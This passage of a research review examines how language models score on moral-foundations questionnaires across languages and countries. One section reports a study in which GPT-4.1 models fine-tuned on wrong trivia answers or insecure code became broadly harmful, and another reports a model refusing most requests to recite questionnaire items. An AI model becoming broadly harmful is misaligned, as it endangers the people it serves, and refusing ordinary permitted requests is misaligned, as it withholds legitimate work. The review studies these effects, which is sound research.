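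The grouping is questionable because it counts Russian as a WEIRD language. Russia is industrialized and has an educated population, but it is not usually considered Western or democratic. Russian respondents' care-binding gap is also much closer to Kenya's than to Ireland's. With only eight languages, moving one to the other group could noticeably change both averages.

A better classification would solve only part of the problem, because averaging would still obscure large differences between languages. GPT-4o-mini's gap is 1.21 in Japanese and 0.12 in Farsi, so it is more informative to look at each language separately.

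For six of the languages, Aksoy also compared the models with human respondents, 100 for each language. With so few respondents, a foundation's average could be off by about 0.16 in either direction by chance. The comparison can therefore detect large mismatches, such as GPT-4o-mini's care score in English, but can't confirm a close match. A more serious limitation for English and Spanish is that no single group of 100 people can represent everyone who speaks the language.

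Aksoy concludes that some models adapt to different cultural contexts while others show biases that reflect the composition of their training data. Adaptation is a plausible explanation for GPT-4o-mini's results in Arabic. However, the study tested only finished models, so it does not establish that the biases reflect the training data.

### The same model on other moral questions

If GPT-4o-mini takes on Arabic speakers' values when it answers in Arabic, we should see a similar effect with other questions. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave this model questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two large international surveys. The model rated acts such as cheating on taxes, abortion, divorce and the death penalty from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The researchers asked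 each question ten times in every language the surveys had used in each country. Where a country had several languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of respondents who took the survey in each one.

The model's answers differed substantially between languages, but the languages with similar answers did not belong to the same language families. The model's answers matched people's best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries tended to be smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys. The model condemned tax cheating and bribery almost equally everywhere, but its answers about political violence varied more between countries than people's did.

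The results for homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex are the most relevant to purity. On these issues, the model's scores for all countries clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries. Vicario and colleagues also describe the model as stricter than people outside those countries. This is hard to reconcile with the clustering, since people in WEIRD countries are usually more permissive about these acts. The reduced variation between countries is therefore a safer finding than the model's greater strictness.

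These results make it less likely that the small Arabic gap reflects a general shift toward local values, but they do not rule out a narrower shift. The MFQ-2 items are mostly about virtues and feelings, while the survey questions require judging specific acts. A model might therefore praise chastity in Arabic without condemning divorce.

### Hindi and Chinese

Aksoy's study includes no South Asian language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about moral dilemmas, but it also reports questionnaire scores in six languages, including Hindi. The researchers gave the original questionnaire to several open models, varied the wording of the prompts, and averaged the answers. Care was relatively high in most languages. Purity stood out above the other foundations in Hindi, while all five scores were fairly high and even in Chinese.

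The Hindi result is in the direction that human data would suggest, since Indian volunteers had a much smaller care-binding gap than American ones. But the paper did not compare these scores with those of Hindi speakers, so the agreement is only approximate.

The first version of the study covered Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu, and the revised version replaced German and Urdu with Arabic and Russian. According to a note in its appendix, the questionnaire figure and the description of each language still come from the earlier set because the authors had not yet redone the figure. Yet the description includes details about both new languages, such as low loyalty in Russian and a fairly flat profile in Arabic. Those details cannot be relied on until the authors publish a figure that includes these languages.

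The evidence for Hindi is somewhat better, because both versions of the text describe high purity. The evidence for Chinese is weaker, because the revised version describes an even profile while the first lists Chinese among the languages where models particularly emphasize care. Farid and colleagues treat the questionnaire only as a supplementary check, since direct answers may depend on the prompt and need not reflect stable values. The averages across models could also hide opposite movements like those of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1.

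### Newer models in Norwegian

The most detailed questionnaire study of newer models uses Norwegian. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compares six open models with 1,282 Norwegians who answered the MFQ-1 in a 2021 web survey. Answers range from 1 to 6, so each foundation's total lies between 6 and 36.

Andersen and Dichas calculated each score from the probability that a model assigned to each digit from 1 to 6 as its next output, instead of asking it to write down a number. They averaged the digits, weighting each by its probability. If a model gave 5 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40%, for example, its score for that item would be 5.4. This uses the model's whole range of possible answers, so the researchers did not have to repeat the question 100 times.

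Only three of the six models passed a test based on the questionnaire's two attention-check items. The others gave flat answers or answers unrelated to the content. The three that failed included both models that specialists at the University of Oslo had adapted to Norwegian, so the study cannot show whether training on more Norwegian text brings a model closer to Norwegian values.

Google's Gemma 4 has the profile that the claim about safety tuning predicts. The table shows its scores when the answer options were in their usual order.

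| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegians | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 11.0 |

Dividing by six converts the gaps to the answer scale. The Norwegian gap is then about 0.9, the same as for politically moderate Americans on this questionnaire, and Gemma 4's is about 1.8. Gemma 4's gap is wider because it agrees almost completely with care and fairness. Its three binding scores are all at least as high as the Norwegian averages. When Andersen and Dichas reversed the order of the answer options and averaged the two sets of results, care fell to 33.0 and fairness to 33.3, but both remained about six points above the human averages.

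Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an exception. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 26.7 on purity, far above Norwegians' 20.0 and as high as their care score. The smaller version scored similarly high on purity and lower than Norwegians on care, but it passed the attention check only when the answer options were in their usual order. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 are both tuned chat models and answered the same Norwegian items, so tuning does not lead to one profile, even within a single language.

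The study used only Norwegian, so it does not test whether Chinese training text explains Qwen3's purity scores, or whether Gemma 4's gap is narrower in Norwegian than in English. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which uses the MFQ-2 and the World Values Survey, argues that American values persist in Chinese models, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its answers.

### What happens when the model plays a Norwegian

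Andersen and Dichas then tried country prompting. They told the models, in Norwegian, to answer as an adult from a representative Norwegian web panel who lives in a Nordic welfare society and has a moderate moral outlook typical of the population. They did not mention the foundations or Norwegians' scores on them in the instruction.

To measure how close a model came to Norwegians, they used the squared Mahalanobis distance:

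d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the model's five foundation scores, μ is the list of Norwegian averages, and Σ describes how much Norwegians vary on each foundation and how their scores move together. A deviation counts for less if Norwegians often differ from each other in the same way. A distance of zero means the model's scores equal the Norwegian averages.

With the instruction, the distance fell from 3.65 to 2.05 for Gemma 4 and from 6.26 to 2.37 for the larger Qwen3 model. Individual respondents' average distance from their own group's mean on this measure is 5, because there are five scores. So even without the instruction, Gemma 4 was closer to the Norwegian average than a typical Norwegian is. Its profile would not be strange for one person, but it matters more in a model because everyone who uses the model encounters the same profile.

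The improvement suggests that the models can produce more typically Norwegian answers than they give by default. But the instruction also asked for a "moderate" outlook, and that word alone may have helped. Gemma 4 deviated mainly in its extremely high care and fairness scores, which any instruction to be moderate would probably lower. Asking the models to answer as a moderate person from another country would show how much of the change depends on mentioning Norway.

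Responses to two other instructions show more clearly that a model can emphasize the binding foundations when told to. One instruction described a person who cares most about protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly. The other described a person devoted to family, community, institutions and tradition. Andersen and Dichas added the difference in the binding average between the two instructions to the difference in the care-and-fairness average. The total, out of a possible 60 points, was 32.6 for Gemma 4 and 21.9 for the larger Qwen3 model. Gemma 4's wide gap is therefore a default, and one short description can change it.

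Andersen and Dichas tested only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a 2026 forum post, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, in four languages. Its author still found inconsistencies in the models' value judgments, but cautions that the post covered too few topics to prove that a model has a coherent set of values for each language.

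## Whether scores from different languages can be compared

GPT-4o-mini's narrow care-binding gap in Arabic might only mean that the model rates almost everything a little below 4. Scores can also differ between languages because of how researchers word the options, how they translate the instructions, or how well the model already knows the questionnaire. Some of these doubts have good replies, but no single study has yet ruled them all out.

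### Flat answers

In Aksoy's study, GPT-4o-mini's six average foundation scores range from 3.46 to 3.92 in Arabic and from 2.79 to 4.90 in English. The model might give the foundations about equal weight in Arabic, or it might habitually choose "describes me fairly well", which counts as 4. The MFQ-2 can't distinguish between these possibilities because it has no items on which agreement lowers the score.

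Egyptian respondents' average scores for the six foundations span 0.86 points, almost twice GPT-4o-mini's 0.46 in Arabic, mainly because Egyptians score equality 0.75 below the average of the other five. This gap is smaller for Irish respondents, at 0.47, whereas GPT-4o-mini's gap is larger in English (1.24) than in Arabic (0.30). We would expect this if a response habit shrank all differences between foundations in Arabic, but not if the model had learned Egyptian values.

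Purity is GPT-4o-mini's second-lowest score in English and its second-highest in Arabic. This is the best evidence that the languages differ by more than a rating habit, because a habit that only pulled scores together would not change their order. But purity is only 0.07 points higher than loyalty in Arabic, and a translation that raised the model's rating of a single purity item by half a point would be enough to explain that gap.

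Reverse-worded items would show more directly whether a model endorses a value or agrees with every statement. The item "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue" could be paired with the statement that children should decide for themselves which rules to follow. Researchers subtract the answer to the reversed item from 6 before averaging. A model that endorses authority would answer 4 and 2, which gives scores of 4 and 4 and an average of 4. A model that answers 4 to everything would get scores of 4 and 2, for an average of 3. The reversed items should avoid words like "not", since Hämmerl and colleagues found that encoders often treat a sentence and its negation alike.

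Another test is to look at each of the 36 items separately. A person with similar scores on every foundation will usually still disagree with some statements. If all 36 averages are close to 4, a habit is more likely. The standard deviations Aksoy reports don't help here, because they measure how much a foundation's score varies between runs, not how much its items differ.

Researchers can also change the response scale to check whether a model favors a particular position or label. If it tends to pick the fourth of five options, reversing their order will turn its 4s into 2s. If it tends to pick "fairly well" wherever that label appears, reversing the order will make no difference, but new labels or a seven-point scale should reveal the tendency.

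A model may have a response bias in one language but not in another. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models share people's tendency to agree with survey statements. Five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish, first by choosing between two labels such as "valid" and "void", then by answering yes or no ("Is this clause valid?"). With the switch to yes or no, GPT-4o gave 70% more answers equivalent to "void" in English and 24% fewer in German.

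All five models moved toward "no" in English. Four did so even when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" means agreement. The models showed no consistent pattern in German or Polish. Braun used seven tasks in English but only one in each of the other languages, so the tasks might explain part of the difference between languages. Still, a correction based on a model's answering habits in English could easily be wrong for Arabic.

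Flat profiles probably have other causes besides a model's poor command of the language. Farid and colleagues describe a comparatively flat profile in Spanish, even though models have plenty of Spanish training text. But GPT-4o-mini's Spanish scores range from 2.37 to 4.18, so the flatness also depends on the model.

### One hundred runs are not one hundred people

Aksoy's statistical tests show clearly that the scores depend on the language. The F-statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, is 2,336 for care, 2,210 for proportionality and 1,340 for loyalty. Values this high are rare in surveys of people. They occur here because a model gives nearly the same answers every time.

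In the simplest case, with the same number of runs in each language, the formula is:

F = number of runs × variance between the languages' averages / variance within languages

Suppose the average scores in two languages differ by only 0.1, with 100 runs per language. The variance between the two averages is 0.005, which the F-test multiplies by the number of runs per language to get 0.5. GPT-4o-mini's scores typically have a standard deviation of about 0.15 from run to run, so the variance within languages is 0.0225. F is the ratio of 0.5 to 0.0225, or about 22, far above the roughly 4 needed for statistical significance. With 100 people per language and a standard deviation of 0.8, the same difference gives an F of 0.8, which is not significant.

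Sometimes scores don't vary at all between runs in the same language. Llama 3.1's care score was exactly 5.00 in every French run and 4.00 in every Russian one. If every language were like this, the within-language variance would be zero, and F, which divides by that variance, would be infinite.

A high F therefore means that the difference is not due to chance variation between runs of the same prompt. But the difference might disappear with a new translation, a reworded instruction or six other items about care, and more runs of the same prompt wouldn't show whether it does. If, for example, the difference between Arabic and English answers had a standard deviation of 0.6 across the six care items, the uncertainty from having only six items would be 0.6/√6, or about 0.24, whether the researchers ran the questionnaire 100 times or a million times.

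*Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* documented the lack of variation in 2024 with GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. The researchers ran the MFQ-2 on it 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of the people in the 19-country survey. The variance of the model's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller, depending on the foundation, so the standard deviation was about 7 to 11 times smaller. This was true even with the settings that make a model's answers most variable.

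Each run samples an answer according to the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so the spread of answers across repeated runs reflects how strongly the model favors one option. It doesn't measure differences between people who grew up in different families, religions or political camps.

The same study found that the correlations between foundations were also very different in GPT-3.5. These correlations are an important part of what the questionnaire measures. Among the Norwegians in the data that Andersen and Dichas used, care and fairness correlate at 0.61, and the binding foundations correlate with each other at 0.64 to 0.67, so people who value loyalty tend to value authority too. Correlations between the two groups of foundations are 0.08 to 0.37. There is no reason to expect random variation between one model's runs to show this pattern.

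Assigning the model different personas produces more meaningful variation. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) separately measures how stable a model's ratings are and how much its scores depend on the persona. One persona raised authority and purity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered most foundations. Researchers could compare the effect of language with these shifts. If changing the prompt language moves the scores much less than changing the persona does, the language effect is small in practice, even if its F-statistic is large.

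### Option labels and forced answers

Trivial changes in format can alter a model's moral judgments even within one language. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reexamined an earlier experiment in which models had to choose which of two groups dies when a self-driving car's brakes fail. The earlier researcher had concluded that models mostly share people's preferences, such as saving humans over pets.

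Oh and Demberg first replicated the results for Llama 2 almost exactly. When they renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed, because it almost always chose (B) when it gave a valid answer. Under the original labels, it had a similar bias toward "Case 1". That bias looked like a preference for saving more lives because the answer that counted as saving more lives appeared about three times as often under "Case 1" as under "Case 2".

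After balancing the options, Oh and Demberg tested four open models with 16 versions of each prompt. They swapped the labels or the content, added separators such as double bars, or turned the last instruction into a question. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was the most consistent, but only 12.6% of its answers were the same in all 16 versions. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the figure was 1.3%, and for the other two models it was practically zero.

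Some of a model's moral answers are more stable than others. Oh and Demberg also looked at dilemmas in which the groups differed in only one respect, and checked whether the model gave the same answer to three versions of the prompt. The larger Llama 3.1 model was inconsistent in 16% of cases when choosing between humans and pets, but in 70% when choosing between men and women, close to the 75% expected from random answers. Wording seems to matter most where a model has no strong preference. On the questionnaire, then, high care scores may be more stable than middling scores on loyalty or purity, and the care-binding gap depends on both.

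Instructions that forbid refusals can also change which option a model chooses. Models often decline to choose who should die, so Oh and Demberg tried telling them never to start an answer with "I". Combined with the (A) and (B) labels, this instruction changed 97% of Llama 2's valid answers. The model had mostly chosen "Case 1" before and now always chose (B), so the new answers hardly revealed preferences that refusals had hidden. With the original labels, the instruction changed about 12% of the larger Llama 3.1 model's answers, about as many as adding separators did.

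Aksoy's instructions were much stricter. They banned apologies, disclaimers, explanations of the model's reasoning, and a list of words including "cannot", "however", "as" and "it". They also banned negative sentences about the subject of the prompt. The lowest answer option, "does not describe me at all", is a negative sentence, so a model that follows this rule closely might avoid that option and score higher on every foundation.

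The rules might also work differently in each language. Aksoy machine-translated the instructions and had native speakers check them. But Japanese, for example, usually leaves out pronouns like "it", so banning the word can't mean quite the same thing there. Perhaps none of this matters much, since the models only had to name one of five options, and the options contain none of the banned words. Giving each model the questionnaire with and without the rules in every language would show how large the effect is.

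### What translation preserves

We have some evidence that translation does not destroy moral content. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. Trained annotators had already marked which of the five original foundations, if any, each post expressed.

Skórski then turned each original and its translation into embeddings and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 if both embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.889, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. Another measure, centered kernel alignment, checks whether posts that resemble each other in English also do so in Polish. It was 0.860, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet also graded samples of the translations and found no problems in 94.6% of them, though a model may miss mistakes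 in its own translations.

The most relevant test used classifiers that detect each foundation in a text. Skórski measured their accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random post expressing the foundation above a random post that does not. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Foundation | Loss of AUROC in Polish, Reddit | Loss of AUROC in Polish, Twitter |
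|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Fairness | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Loyalty | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Authority | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Purity | 0.001 | 0.011 |

These losses are small. Skórski attributes the larger loss for authority to differences in how Poles express it, not to translation errors. However, the Polish texts are translations of English posts, so they don't show how Poles write about authority. No Polish speakers labeled the translations either, so we don't know whether they would see the same moral content.

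When a questionnaire is translated, a statement about purity has to stay equally strong as well as recognizably about purity. If a translation made every statement about authority somewhat harsher, a classifier could rank the posts just as well as before, but people and models would agree with the statements less. Skórski found, for example, that a neutral English phrase about sleeping with someone became much coarser in Polish. The topic stayed the same, but a reader who dislikes foul language would react differently.

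Skórski tested only one language pair, in one direction, and did not test questionnaire items or answer options. The options may be a bigger problem than the items, because professionals translated the MFQ-2's items. Options like "moderately" and "fairly well" might be further apart in meaning in one language than in another, which would affect all 36 answers.

The best way to address doubts about translation is to compare the model with people who answered the same translated questionnaire. If an Arabic item is milder than the English one, Arabic speakers will also agree with it more, so the difference between the model's score and theirs will be less affected. This only works if the model reacts to the wording as people do, and it does not help with instructions that people never saw. Researchers can separate the effects of the instructions and the items by combining English instructions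 with Arabic items and vice versa.

### Items in the training data

The questionnaire may be in models' training data. If the English items and Americans' average scores on them appeared there many times, a model might reproduce those scores in English but not in Arabic, and the gap would look like a cultural difference.

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) measured 21 models' familiarity with four questionnaires, including the MFQ-1. When they hid the most important word of an MFQ-1 item, the models recovered it 35% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 81% of the time. When naming the foundation that an item belongs to, the models scored 0.95 out of 1 on average, where guessing would give 0.2.

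The models could have matched items to foundations and filled in hidden words without having memorized the test. Knowing the foundations' names is enough to tell that an item about respecting authority belongs to authority, and some of the hidden words are easy to guess from context. In a harder task, the models had to write out an item given only its number. Most did badly, and their attempts resembled the real items less than a general description of the foundation did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 97% of these requests but reproduced the items almost exactly when it complied. The models recalled the MFQ-1 less well than popular tests of personality and values.

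Han and colleagues also asked the models to choose the answer that would produce a given score. On the MFQ-1, the models missed the target by 0.68 points on average, compared with 2.17 for random choices. This suggests that models can control their scores fairly well when told to, but it does not show that they do so unprompted.

The study used only English items and did not include the MFQ-2. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* describes the MFQ-2 as too new to be in GPT-3.5's training data, which was reasonable for that model. The questionnaire has been public since 2023, so the argument no longer holds for recently trained models. Researchers could check for familiarity by writing new items about the same foundations. If a model's English scores change a lot with the new items while its Arabic scores do not, familiarity with the published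 English items is a likely reason.

### Whether the questionnaire measures anything in a model

Even a reliable difference in scores between languages might not reflect a difference in moral values. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review psychological testing of models and treat its validity as unresolved. Researchers still disagree about whether the tests capture meaningful patterns in a model or only imitation of how people answer. Psychologists also assume that traits are stable, but models' answers depend on prompts and context, which calls that assumption into question.

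Ye and colleagues consider measurement invariance especially difficult with language models, because a concept like purity may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. They think studies that only administer a questionnaire and report the scores have limited scientific value. They want researchers to also check whether scores are consistent across prompts and whether items group together as the theory requires. By this standard, most evidence about language differences is preliminary.

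Ye and colleagues define a model's traits as systematic patterns in its answers and avoid claims about inner states. This makes validity easier to test, because we can check whether the scores change when the model's behavior does.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three GPT-4.1 models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models broadly harmful, and then on correct answers, which partly reversed the damage. They rescaled the MFQ-2 scores so that −0.5 meant full agreement with the original models' moral orientation and 0.5 meant full agreement with its opposite. The average rose from −0.17 to 0.09 after the harmful training and fell to −0.30 after the correction, so the questionnaire did detect a real change in behavior.

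The result was not consistent, however. When the researchers trained the models on insecure code instead, they also became more harmful, but their average MFQ-2 score moved the other way, from −0.17 to −0.29. Even in the models trained on trivia, purity and equality did not show the reversal on the questionnaire. Vaugrante and colleagues attribute some of the noise to ambiguous items. In comparisons between languages, a large change in care is therefore easier to trust than a small change in purity.

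### A minimum design

Any credible study needs control items, for which the researchers expect no difference between languages. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), models judged short stories in nine languages. For 15 stories, the right judgment might depend on how well a country's institutions work, while the other nine were controls for which this should not matter. The models' ratings varied between languages as much for the controls as for the other stories. Without the controls, the researchers could have mistaken ordinary variation between languages for an effect of institutions.

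A minimum design for comparing English and Arabic could use the 36 items of the MFQ-2, 36 reverse-worded counterparts and 12 control items with no moral content. The counterparts would help show whether a model gives similar answers regardless of what the items say. Because they are new, they would also reduce the influence of memorization. Each language would need two independent translations of the instructions and answer options (for English, two versions translated back from Arabic), four wordings of the prompt and both orders of the options. Researchers should allow refusals and report the number in each language.

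The researchers would then calculate the care-binding gap for each of the 16 versions in each language. They could conclude that the gap is narrower in Arabic if it is narrower in nearly all matched versions, if it stays narrower when they leave out any single item, and if the control items show no similar difference. To say that the model's answers have moved closer to those of Arabic speakers, they would also need answers from people who saw the same translated items.

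Such a study could ask each question only once per version if the researchers read off the probability of each answer, as Andersen and Dichas did. With 16 versions of 84 items in each of two languages, that comes to 2,688 questions per model, fewer than the 7,200 needed to run the MFQ-2 100 times in two languages.

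## Models compared with people in the same countries

Researchers can compare a language model with Egyptians in two ways. They can give the model the questionnaire and check how closely its own answers resemble those of Egyptians, or they can ask it how an average Egyptian would answer and check whether the estimate is right. GPT-4o-mini's own care score in English is 4.90, but it might correctly estimate that Japanese respondents average about 3.0. A wrong estimate would be a mistake about other people and would not necessarily reveal anything about the model's own profile.

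A model's own answers matter most to ordinary users, who rarely tell a chatbot to answer as somebody else. Its estimates of how other people would answer matter to those who use models to predict public opinion. Country prompting covers two slightly different tasks: playing one person ("You are from China") and predicting a typical answer ("How would the average Chinese person answer?"). Researchers usually compare the results of both with the same survey averages.

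### GPT models' estimates for 48 countries

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the MFQ-2. They wanted to know whether models could stand in for human participants, as some academics have suggested. Dolan (2026) describes the method in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The human data came from 90,802 people, and the team weighted their answers to match each country's population by age and sex. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, answered each question ten times, producing 103,680 answers in total. That number equals 48 countries × 36 items × 10 repetitions × 6, so the team probably tested six versions of GPT.

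The estimates were wrong in a consistent way. For the United States, Canada and Australia, the models overestimated people's overall moral concern, meaning how strongly they endorse the foundations in general. For Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia, they underestimated it. The errors also depended on the foundation:

| Foundation | Typical error in the models' estimates |
|---|---|
| Care | Too high, particularly for Western countries |
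| Authority | Too high for Western countries |
| Equality | Too low for most countries, particularly less Western ones |
| Purity | Too low for most countries, particularly less Western ones |

A simple bias toward care and fairness would explain the models' errors on care and purity, but not their overestimates of authority in Western countries, because it should lower every authority score. It also would not explain their low estimates for equality, which is half of what the MFQ-1 called fairness.

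Zewail and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, says different AI systems can reproduce the same kinds of distorted views. All the models tested are now old. La Nación's *Los LLM como ChatGPT suelen priorizar los valores morales occidentales*, a first-person account of the study, dates the GPT queries to 2024 and says it is still unclear whether newer models make the same errors.

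### What the distance measures

To sum up how far off the models were for each country, Zewail and colleagues used the Euclidean distance. For six foundations, its standard formula is:

d = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²)

Here m₁ to m₆ are the model's estimates for the six foundations and h₁ to h₆ are the averages among people. A distance of zero means all six estimates equal those averages. Dolan reports that the distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

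Squaring removes the sign of each error, so the distance does not show whether an estimate was too high or too low. The distance also does not distinguish between scoring all the foundations too high or too low and misjudging their weight relative to each other. The two estimates for Egypt in this table are invented, but the Egyptian averages come from the survey behind the MFQ-2.

| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance | Gap |
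|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian respondents | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 | | 0.12 |
| Estimate A | 3.88 | 3.06 | 3.87 | 3.92 | 3.68 | 3.69 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| Estimate B | 4.88 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.02 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

Estimate A is half a point too low on every foundation but gets the care-binding gap exactly right. Estimate B is closer to the Egyptian averages by Euclidean distance, but its gap is wider than Ireland's. A therefore better reflects how much Egyptians value loyalty and purity relative to care. So a large distance for a Middle Eastern country does not prove that the model has given it a Western profile. The separate finding that the models underestimate purity is better evidence of a Western profile.

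Some people tend to agree with any statement, and the MFQ-2 cannot correct for this. This tendency could partly explain the models' errors in level, because a model that does not reproduce it will appear to underestimate those people's moral concern even if it is right about their priorities. The tendency would not explain why the models err in opposite directions on care and purity.

### Stereotypes or too little variation

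Zewail and colleagues describe the errors as stereotyping. They draw on research showing that people tend to overestimate good traits in groups like their own and underestimate them in others. The models' high estimates for Western countries and low ones for other countries resemble this pattern.

But a model could produce the same pattern without favoring anyone, just by giving every country similar scores. In Sales (2025), an earlier account of the project from the university, Aliah Zewail describes a "cultural blindness" in which the models assume everyone endorses moral values to the same degree. We can write this as:

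estimate = w × true average + (1 − w) × default value

The weight w is 1 if the model's estimates match each country's average exactly, and 0 if it gives every country the same default. The average authority score is 3.49 in Ireland and 4.18 in Egypt. With a default of 3.8 and a weight of 0.3 (both invented), the model would estimate 3.71 for Ireland, which is 0.22 too high, and 3.91 for Egypt, which is 0.27 too low.

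Estimates that vary too little between countries could explain why the models overestimated authority in Western countries and underestimated overall moral concern elsewhere. In the survey behind the MFQ-2, scores on all six foundations tend to rise with cultural distance from the United States, so such estimates will be too high for Western countries and too low for distant ones. Japan would be a useful test because its people gave some of the lowest ratings in that survey. A model biased toward the West should underestimate Japanese scores, whereas one whose estimates just vary too little should overestimate them.

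Too little variation cannot explain all of the models' errors, though. Purity scores are low in most Western countries, so a default in the middle of the human range would make the estimates for those countries too high. Zewail and colleagues found that the models underestimated purity in most countries, so the default for purity must be low. The default must be high for care and low for equality.

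High care with low equality is also the profile that chat models typically gave for themselves in Aksoy's English tests, and GPT-4o-mini's purity score in English was its second lowest. When models lack knowledge of a country, they may fill the gaps with answers close to their own. They could also be drawing on what they have learned about Americans, whose averages have a similar shape. Researchers could test this by asking the same model for its own answers and for its estimates of each country, then checking whether its errors lean toward its own answers or the American averages.

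Other studies have also found too little variation. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' outputs with international survey data and found that the models tend to understate the moral differences between cultures. Vicario and colleagues varied the prompt language and found a similar problem in GPT-4o-mini's answers to the World Values Survey.

However, the models' accuracy varied by country. UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o estimated overall moral concern more accurately for Western nations. It could still have overestimated concern there, but by a smaller margin than its errors elsewhere. A conference abstract by the same team, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (2026), reports that the models did especially badly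 for the Middle East.

Atari suggests that the models may be more accurate about countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. A free press could give models more honest text to learn from. But countries with a free press also tend to be rich and have many internet users, and the MFQ-2 may work better there, so press freedom may not be the reason.

### Tests in local languages and with another theory

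The models might have done badly on non-Western countries because researchers asked about them in English. To check, Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language. They used translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. According to Dolan, the models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

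This test is stronger than changing the prompt language alone, because people and models saw the same translated items. The result also fits GPT-4o-mini's answers in Arabic, which had about the right relative emphasis but were too low overall. The finding that values were underestimated does not show whether the estimates in local languages had the right care-binding gap.

Zewail and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different theory, morality-as-cooperation, which treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of living together. It distinguishes seven cooperative strategies, including family values, reciprocity and bravery. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, they again found large errors for non-Western populations, so the errors are not limited to the MFQ-2 or its troublesome purity items. Differences in how readily people agree with statements could still explain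 the errors if agreement also raises every score on the second questionnaire.

Like the 19-country survey, the main survey was online, and Dolan notes that its participants may be more educated and globally connected than other people in their countries. Weighting by age and sex does not correct for this.

### Six open models play people from 19 countries

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a small and a large version each of Meta's Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen on the 19 countries from the survey behind the MFQ-2. Each prompt contained the questionnaire task and a short persona naming the country. Münker collected 50 sets of answers for each combination of model and country, and concludes that the models "systematically homogenize moral diversity", meaning they make countries look more alike than they are.

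The distances Münker reports between model and human answers need correcting before anyone can use them. Münker calls them mean absolute differences, but some are too large to be that. For example, Mistral's small model has a reported distance of 4.79 from Egyptian answers. Egyptians average 4.18 across the six foundations, so even a model that answered 1 to every item would differ from them by only about 3.2 on average. Münker gives no formula and provides the code only on request.

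The figures are consistent with Euclidean distances over the six foundation scores. Mistral's small model answered almost the same way for every country, so its six scores should be close to one fixed profile. The reported distances from that profile are 4.79 for Egypt and 1.71 for Japan. If these were sums of absolute differences, the sum between the Egyptian and Japanese averages could be at most 4.79 + 1.71 = 6.50, but it is 8.70. The Euclidean distance between the two averages is 3.58, which is compatible with both reported figures.

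We can also check this against individual countries. A model that scored 2.2 on every foundation would have a Euclidean distance of 4.9 from Egypt and 1.5 from Japan. For all but New Zealand and Nigeria of the ten countries in the earlier table of human averages, the distance from this flat profile is within about 0.3 of Münker's figure. This does not prove which formula Münker used, but it is a reasonable basis for interpreting the figures.

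If they are Euclidean distances, dividing by the square root of six, or about 2.45, gives a typical error per foundation. The next table does this for each model's average over all 19 countries. It also shows how many of the 36 items had significantly different answers between countries for each model, counting *p*-values below 0.05 in Münker's results.

| Model | Items that differ between countries | Average reported distance | Typical error per foundation |
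|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 1.64 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 (13 not computable) | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 (1 not computable) | 3.49 | 1.42 |
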